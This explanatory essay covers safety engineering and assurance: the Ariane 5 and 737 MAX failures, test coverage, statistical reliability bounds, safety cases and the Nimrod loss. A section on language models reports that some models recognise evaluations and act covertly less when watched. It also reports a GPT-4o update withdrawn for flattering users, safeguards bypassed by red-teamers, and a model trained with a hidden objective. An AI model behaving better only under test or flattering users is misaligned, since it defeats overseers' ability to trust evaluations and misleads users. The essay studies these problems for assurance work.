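The supplier had met its specification, which required the unit to stop its processor after any such error. Stopping is sensible when a chip breaks, because the other unit can take over, but it does not help against a common-cause failure, such as the same mistake in both units. The project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so engineers testing against it did not have to include the higher speed.

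Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. They simulated many complete flights and had originally meant to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

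The turntable test would have counted as verification if the specification had included the trajectory. As with the Mars Polar Lander, whether the failure was in verification or validation depends on which document the software is compared with. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also blamed engineers' view that software was correct until shown to be at fault. It wanted them to assume that software was faulty until shown to be correct.

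### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply into the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings just after take-off, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes.

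Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed this hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice at once, counteract the movement and follow the standard procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself. To check the classification, it put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would. But the simulator did not reproduce a failed sensor, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the crews of the two aircraft had to recognise several problems at once instead of the one tested in the simulator.

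Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have both suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's guidance, which presumed a response within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes an international panel of regulators who found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. The panel's own report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a mistake much like the one Ariane's engineers had made: Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without examining closely enough whether they still applied.

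The missing check was a simulator session in which the sensor fails without warning, every resulting alarm goes off, and ordinary airline crews have to work out what is wrong. Boeing already had a reason to run one, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", while another responded in about four. The assumption about pilots had some basis, since the crew of the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash had the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. But a system that depends on pilots responding correctly needs more than an assumption that holds for some pilots some of the time.

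In the accidents, MCAS violated one of Boeing's own design requirements, that it must not interfere with recovery from a dive, so the problem was not limited to the requirement about pilots. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft told Congress that MCAS put the aircraft into a dive when the crew did not counteract it "as we assumed" they would. A test that assumed the crew would counteract MCAS would therefore have passed it on this requirement too.

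The same aircraft also had an ordinary verification failure. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that comes on when the two sensors disagree. The software tied the alert to an optional display, so the alert failed to work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in July 2015, found it in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. A tester could have found it just by feeding two different readings to an aircraft without the optional display.

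Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts it among three missed chances to discover the bad sensor before the Lion Air crash. This qualifies Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, though the claim still seems right about the main causes.

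### Review, analysis, test and proof

Aviation's good record on verification comes from methods that Bloomfield and Rushby call quite elementary, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing.

In a *review*, people read the requirements, design and code to look for mistakes. They can notice that something is missing, which the other methods rarely reveal, but they can only question what they can see. On Ariane 5, the decision to leave three variables unprotected was hard to find in the mass of documents. The inquiry recommended that outside reviewers examine the substance of arguments instead of checking that each step had been done.

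*Analysis* works out how a system will behave without running it. A tool might examine every conversion in a program and list those that could overflow. Analysis can cover all values in a range at once, but the analyst has to supply the range. The Ariane designers did this analysis and found the dangerous variable, but dismissed it because they assumed the speeds of a different rocket.

A *test* runs the actual system, so it can catch a faulty chip or an error the compiler made when translating the program into machine code. But it shows only what happened in the cases tried. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a million of them per second would need more than half a million years to try them all.

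A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after around 20 person-years of work. A proof doesn't show that the property is the one that matters or that its assumptions about the outside world are true. Engineers could prove that the hoist's controller never releases the brake before it detects current in the motor, but the load would still fall if the motor had a disconnected wire.

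The first difficulty in verifying a language model is stating the property to be proved. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that correctness is hard both to specify and to check for an assistant used for correspondence, research or programming. Nobody has written a formula for "do not help with a fraud", for example. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, such as those that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, but there "do not turn towards the other aircraft" has a geometrical meaning.

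### Measuring what the tests have exercised

Engineers also need to know whether they have tested enough. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, deals with this partly through *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Engineers first write tests from the requirements. They then look for code that these tests did not reach, which suggests that a test or requirement is missing or that the code is left over.

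The measure gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. For software whose failure would be major, the tests must execute every statement. For hazardous failures, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. For catastrophic failures, the standard also requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

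Suppose the hoist's controller runs the motor upwards if the worker is pressing "up" and either the load is within the limit or an inspector has turned a test key. The key lets the inspector lift a test weight above the limit.

lift = pressed AND (within limit OR key)

Four tests are enough.

| Test | "Up" pressed | Within limit | Key turned | Motor lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
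| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the button, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the load, and of tests 3 and 4 for the key. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions can need as few as 21 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination would take about a million.

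Now suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes

lift = (pressed AND within limit) OR key

This version passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it as well. But the hoist now starts lifting as soon as the inspector turns the key, even if nobody presses the button. A tester who checked whether the motor ever runs without the button pressed would find the mistake, but the coverage figure gives no reason to check. Both versions also omit the limit switch at the top of the chain, and coverage cannot reveal the omission because it measures only the conditions in the code.

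Bloomfield and Rushby separate what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. "We ran MC/DC tests and found no errors" is a measurement. To support a claim about the program, engineers also need a theory of what such tests can detect. The conversion that caused the Ariane 5 failure, for example, had run on every Ariane 4 flight that used the software, so any coverage tool would have marked that line as executed.

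Coverage means even less for a language model. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and a single prompt exercises most of it. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set in training, which contain no written decisions to cover. Some researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. But in a 2020 study of image classifiers, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests that activated more neurons detected fewer defects.

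### How much a clean run of tests proves

Statistical testing treats the system as a sealed box. Engineers draw trials at random from the situations it will meet and count the failures. Suppose a cut-out fails on a fraction p of overloads. The probability that it works in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is below 5%, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so engineers who see one reject that value of p. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

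(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. To show that a cut-out fails on no more than 1 overload in 100, engineers need about 300 clean trials. If one of the trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and they need about 470.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials or hours without a failure |
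|---|---|
| One cut-out fails on at most 1 overload in 100 | 300 trials |
| Both fail together on at most 1 in 500 | 1,500 trials |
| Both fail together on at most 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 trials |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Testing the cut-outs as a pair can catch failures with a shared cause, which multiplying their separate failure rates would miss. However, the trials must include that cause. Fifteen hundred overloads in a warm, dry laboratory, for example, will not show how damp affects both cut-outs.

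The last row is the aviation target for catastrophic failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines how engineers might show that software meets it. Testing many copies at once helps, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years. Engineers could also install several programs written by separate teams, which would almost never fail together if each failed rarely and independently. But they would have to demonstrate that independence, which takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability itself. Independence was already in doubt, because in a 1980s experiment, 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

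Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a program run for t hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give roughly even odds of another thousand, but much lower odds of another million. An observer who starts with a stronger belief, for example because the program is very simple, can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test.

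Aviation regulators do not require a test that is impossible to carry out, and DO-178C assigns software no failure probability. Like IEC 61508, it calls for stricter methods where a failure would be more serious, on the theory that these methods leave fewer mistakes. The safety record suggests that the theory is right, at least for the kinds of programs aircraft makers have written so far.

### Driving to safety

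Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

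Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has since accumulated miles by carrying paying passengers. It reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate at that distance would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, still higher than the human rate. People have also died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. Such a crash counts if the aim is to measure all deaths in crashes involving the cars, but not if it is to measure only deaths the software caused.

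The evidence on injuries is much clearer because they are far more common than deaths. RAND's calculation required only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and Waymo now has enough data to compare injury rates directly. The company reports a rate of serious-injury crashes about 90% below that of human drivers on comparable roads. This is its own figure, though a peer-reviewed journal has published an analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. The data come from a few cities, most of them warm, and from software that the company kept changing. They are good evidence about its taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco, but weak evidence about how the cars would handle heavy snow.

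### The premises, and whether AI models meet them

The bound of 3/n follows only if four premises hold. Engineers must know the usage profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in use, so that they can draw trials from it. The trials must be independent. The system must stay the same from the test to the last day of use, and it must behave in the test as it would in use. The hoist's cut-out comes close to meeting all four, since it responds only to how heavy the load is, whether the load is an inspector's test weight or an engine.

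AI developers now know more about how people use their systems. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified a large sample of real conversations and put the traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. This tests the model on a nearly representative sample of recent use, but not on what people will do with new abilities or on the different requests a fraudster will try after one is blocked.

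Most published safety tests are further from real use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper which argues that single-question tests can miss failures that develop over a conversation. In the paper's example, a user disguises a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative, asking a series of questions that each look harmless alone.

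The volume of messages matters too. A million representative messages without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that bound allows 7,500 failures a day.

Independence also fails in more ordinary ways. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, or ask ten about one passage, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. In a 2024 paper on error bars for AI evaluations, Miller found that allowing for such clusters could more than triple the margin of error. If the margin triples, 900 questions give about as much precision as 100 independent ones. The turns of a conversation are not independent either, so the Anthropic paper counts each conversation as one trial, which fails if any reply is inappropriate. It also warns that questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case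 a right answer may only show that the model has seen the question before.

AI systems also change more often than cut-outs. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. A small change can also affect behaviour in unrelated areas. When Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it began to give malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the instructions and tools it had during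 the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Even machines have violated the last premise. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to limit their pollution properly only during those tests. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on the road.

A language model can do this without being programmed to, because telling a test from real use only requires reading the prompt. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

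A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the share of test runs in which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also more often reasoned about being tested, and it acted covertly more often when the researchers removed that reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised the tests.

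By February 2026 the problem had begun to prevent evaluations from producing a result. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without far more work.

How much the bound rises depends on the share of trials the model recognises as tests, which nobody can observe. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials and, in the worst case, behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises only the 13% of trials in which it says it is being tested, 8,700 still count as evidence, and the bound rises from 3 to 3.4 in 10,000. If it silently recognises 90%, only 1,000 count and the bound is 30 in 10,000. Replaying real conversations helps, as driving on the road did with the diesels, because they contain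 fewer clues that the model is being tested. Replay is harder with a model that can send emails or spend money, because testers have to fake the consequences.

### What adversarial testing can show

Developers can reply that they do not rely on random trials. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and one clever attempt may reveal more than a million ordinary questions. They are right when the aim is to find failures. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model has violated the requirement that it must not do so, whatever the usage profile and however the trials depend on one another. Similarly, one pilot who took 10 seconds was enough to show that Boeing's four-second assumption was unsafe.

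When a red team finds nothing, the result shows how much effort the system withstood. It doesn't give a failure probability, because the team's attempts are not a sample of anything. Similarly, American testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes experts with tools need to break in, and a buyer can compare that with how soon the police will arrive. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. That is a real improvement, although 7 hours is still a short time for an attack.

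Such ratings hold only against attackers no more skilled than the testers. Anthropic had 183 people spend more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of new safeguards, and none found a general way past them. It then opened an updated version to the public in February 2025. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them using a single method for every level. A safe's rating also lasts longer, because a burglar needs physical tools, while a working attack on an AI safeguard can be posted online for others to copy.

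Bloomfield and Rushby think that all such tests from the outside give very little confidence, since nobody knows how the model works inside. They would put more effort into a separate *guard*, a simpler component that checks the model's output, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. An ordinary computer program can check that a delivery plan gets every parcel to its destination, but the guard for a model that writes emails will probably have to be another AI model. According to the Anthropic paper that Kumari describes, AI models used as judges may rate a harmful answer as safe because it comes with a warning. If such a judge notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no observed failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

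Software engineers sometimes estimate how many mistakes their testers miss by planting known ones in a program and counting how many the testers find. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. An experiment with four teams and one planted fault is too small to give a detection rate, but outside testers usually have the same access as the team that failed.

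## Safety cases: the argument that a system is safe enough

The designer of the workshop hoist now has a load calculation, a hazard log, a fault tree, a risk model and a folder of test results. An inspector who receives all of this still has to judge whether it shows that people can safely use the hoist. A *safety case* is the argument that it does. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes it as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that the risk of using a system in a stated context is low enough to accept. Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, includes the context because almost anything, such as a house brick, is dangerous if people use it in an unexpected way.

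### How it differs from other safety documents

A *test report* on the hoist might record that the overload cut-outs stopped the motor in all 1,500 test overloads. The reader still has to decide whether 1,500 is enough, and whether overloads in a laboratory resemble those in a workshop. A *certificate of compliance* confirms that the hoist meets a standard, such as a minimum thickness for the rod. That is reassuring only if the people who wrote the standard had this kind of hoist in mind. A *risk assessment*, usually done at one point in time, lists the hazards and estimates how often each will hurt somebody. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* says a safety case should also show that somebody will keep checking whether the protections work.

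All three documents can serve as evidence in a safety case. The engineers then add the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim that the hoist is safe enough. A document without this reasoning is not a safety case, even if the company calls it one. Kelly, who has reviewed a number of safety cases, often found the reasoning missing. In those cases, engineers had supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables and left readers to guess how these related to the safety objectives.

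The document, strictly called the *safety case report*, summarises the argument and refers to detailed evidence kept elsewhere. It should identify the exact version of the system, its expected lifetime and anything the engineers left out of the argument, such as sabotage. Most reports contain arguments about the product ("this brake held 1,000 kg with the power off") and about the process ("qualified engineers designed this brake using the methods in IEC 61508"). Engineers usually regard process arguments as weaker, because careful people can still design a bad brake.

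### Rules and goals

Under *prescriptive* regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules and a company shows that it has followed them. Under *goal-setting* regulation, the regulator states the result it wants, such as a risk as low as reasonably practicable. The company chooses how to achieve that result and has to convince the regulator, with a safety case, that its choice is good enough.

Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a rule that backfired on an offshore platform. It required water spray to cover the whole production deck. The pumps could supply only so much seawater, so the company had to use fine nozzles to cover everything, and corrosion from the seawater kept blocking them. Yet much of the deck could not sustain a fire. If the company had been free to protect only the areas that could, it could have used larger nozzles that did not block and sprayed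 more water on those areas.

A drawback of goal-setting is that the company needs people who can make such judgments, and the regulator needs people who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Where thousands of workshops use similar hoists, a rule requiring yearly inspection of each hoist saves them all from arguing about how often is enough. Wilkinson, a consultant who worked on Britain's offshore safety regime in the 1990s, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that regulators often combine the two approaches.

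### From reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965. Other industries adopted them partly in response to accidents, above all the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people.

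The fire most likely started because nobody had told the night shift that a pump was missing its safety valve. The day shift had removed the valve and fitted a temporary cover. When another pump stopped that evening, the night shift started this one, and flammable liquid leaked out and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into connected pipelines, which fed the fire. The crew had switched the platform's own fire pumps to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

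Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Kelly writes that in accidents like this one, the designers and operators had safety standards and were not wholly ignorant of the dangers, but had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Cullen recommended that operators demonstrate this in a safety case for each installation. He also wanted some prescriptive rules to remain.

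HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993 and that, after 30 November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The company had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level.

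By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample, almost 45% of the issues concerned engineering, and another 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies responded by fitting new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes, among other changes.

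### Two ways to draw an argument

Engineers first wrote safety cases as prose, and many still do. But a long argument full of cross-references is hard to follow, and two readers may interpret it differently. In the 1990s, two British groups therefore developed ways to diagram safety arguments, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday reasoning. The consultancy Adelard produced *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE), and the University of York produced the *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN).

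| Role in the argument | Name in CAE | Name in GSN | Example from the hoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Claim | Goal | The load will not fall |
| How lower statements support it | Argument | Strategy | Deal separately with each way it could fall |
| Something the engineers measured or calculated | Evidence | Solution | The test report on the brake |
| The conditions under which it holds | Part of the claim, or a side claim | Context or assumption | A dry workshop |

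In both notations, the main claim goes at the top, and engineers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Kelly's example is the control system of an industrial press. One of the smaller claims is that after a certain point in its stroke, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. The minimal cut sets of a fault tree and tests aimed at that hazard support this claim.

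The notations differ mainly in emphasis. A CAE argument should explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one, while a GSN strategy may only describe how the engineers divided the upper claim. GSN puts the justification in a separate symbol, which the engineers can leave out. Both kinds of diagram make unsupported claims easier to find, but they don't improve a bad argument.

### A safety case for the hoist

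The top claim in the hoist's safety case is that it is acceptably safe for trained staff to lift loads of up to 1,000 kg straight up, in a dry workshop with nobody beneath the hook, for 20 years. The designer defines "acceptably" to mean that no single hazard may kill a worker more than once in 100,000 years on average. The designer also expects workers to break the rule against standing beneath the hook one time in ten.

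The designer then splits the claim by hazard. A full case would also have branches for crushed hands and electric shocks, but the branch for falling loads is enough to show the method.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rod will not break in ordinary lifts | The load calculation, with a reliability index of 4; regular inspection for cracks | Workshops lift only engines, and cracks grow slowly enough for an inspector to catch them |
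| The brake will hold the load | Tests with a 1,000 kg weight and the power off | Workshops replace the brake's spring before it weakens |
| The hook will not jam against the casing | A test of the limit switch at the start of every shift; a relay that prevents reversed running | Workers actually do the test |
| The two cut-outs will fail together on at most 1 overload in 500 | The fault tree, which gives about 1 in 900; 1,500 test overloads without a failure | The cut-outs share no causes of failure beyond those in the calculation |
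| There is no other serious way for the load to fall | FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and the fault tree | The hoist in the workshop matches the drawings |

The last row, which claims that the list of hazards is complete, is easy to forget. Even if the first four claims are true, the load could still fall for a reason they don't cover. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, but if the designer writes the claim down, a reviewer can see that the top claim depends on it and look for a missing hazard.

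The assumptions also show who has to do what after the sale. The designer can choose the steel for the rod, but the workshop decides whether anybody tests the limit switch. If the staff stop testing it, the safety case no longer applies to their hoist, and the designer may never find out.

### A defeater: one fuse for both cut-outs

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. It may contradict a claim, as a report of a fallen load would. It may show that a piece of evidence is faulty. Or it may show that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim above it, as in the next example.

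Suppose an electrician reviewing the hoist's case notices that both cut-outs draw their power through the same fuse. The motor has a separate supply, so if the fuse blows, the motor keeps pulling and neither cut-out can stop it. If the fuse is already blown in 1 overload out of 100, the cut-outs fail together at least five times as often as the case allows. The overload hazard would then kill a worker about once in 20,000 years, rather than the once in 100,000 years that the designer had accepted.

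All the evidence in that row of the table is still accurate. The analyst calculated the fault tree correctly, but from a drawing that did not show where the cut-outs get their power. The technician ran 1,500 overloads without a failure, but in a laboratory where the fuse never blew. Rechecking either document would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim.

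The designer can answer this defeater by rewiring the cut-outs so that the motor runs only while both have power. A blown fuse then stops the hoist, and the brake holds the load. The designer should record the objection, the change and a test in which somebody removes the fuse, so that nobody undoes the change later to save money. The new wiring raises another doubt, because workers may bypass the cut-outs if the hoist keeps stopping.

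### Judging confidence with Assurance 2.0

A reviewer who has found one defeater cannot know how many others remain. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which asks engineers to search for defeaters systematically and record how they answered each one. Engineers may stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, a condition Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasibility*.

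Their method also allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Engineers can split a claim into parts, as the designer did with the hazards. They can make a vague claim precise, as with "acceptably safe", or calculate one value from others. They can transfer a claim from one object to another, for example from the hoist in the laboratory to others of the same design. Finally, they can infer a claim from a piece of evidence that directly supports it.

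Wherever possible, each step should be *deductive*, meaning that if all the claims below are true, the upper claim must be too. Splitting the falling-load claim into four hazards is not deductive, because there may be a fifth. It becomes deductive once the designer adds the claim that there are no others. That claim may still be wrong, but people can challenge it because it is stated explicitly.

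*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term *theory* for an argument that engineers can reuse from one safety case to another. For example, a theory might be the argument that 1,500 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. Anyone who uses it must show that its conditions hold, including that the trials resemble real use.

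The reviewer weighs evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the cut-outs fail together on 1 overload in 900, the technician had a 19% chance of getting through 1,500 trials without a failure. That chance was the same whether or not the cut-outs shared a fuse, because the fuse never blew in the laboratory. The clean run is therefore no evidence that their power supplies are separate. If the fuse had blown as often in the laboratory as in the workshop, the chance of a clean run with a shared fuse would have been below 1 in 10 million.

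A more demanding check is a *counter-case*, the best argument someone can build that the system is *unsafe*. For the hoist, the counter-case might examine everything a worker in a hurry could bypass. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much time this kind of check can take. Six people spent about four person-months applying Assurance 2.0 to one AI developer's case, and their review included three counter-cases. They found important problems, though the two who formally weighed the evidence valued the exercise more than its results.

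Some researchers go further and calculate a probability that the top claim is true. If the designer is 95% sure of each of the five claims about falling loads, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is about 77%. If at most one claim can be false, it is 75%. But the 95% is a guess. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway of NASA, reports little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of a technique usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

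*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports similar doubts among practitioners but uses Assurance 2.0 because it might still help people compare safety cases. The method is not yet common. In a study of 19 practitioners, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, the RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

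Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The same passages describe a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

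*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in preparing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, were neither closed nor properly mitigated. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel pipes ran close to pipes at 400 degrees. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had got used to them.

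In terms of the hoist's table, the Nimrod team accepted the top claim before filling in the rows. They treated open hazards as unfinished paperwork when they should have counted them as defeaters.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They also assessed old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. He had seen GSN charts yards long and warned that such complexity gives people false comfort. Many of these criticisms had been made before. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector had called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

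Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people to manage risk and not assume safety. In a speech to the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last; Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD reviewed and rejected risk cases.

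Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security, but he recommended that the MOD keep them, and in 2017 he still called them invaluable when people use them properly.

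### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem is the idea of a safety case itself. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing that the United States adopt safety cases. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalls that she read everything she could find about them and ended up writing a paper against them.

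Her first argument concerns *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fit. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many students guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess, so each answer seemed to confirm it. Engineers whose task is to show that a hoist is safe may do the same, and their deadlines and salaries add pressure to reach that conclusion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

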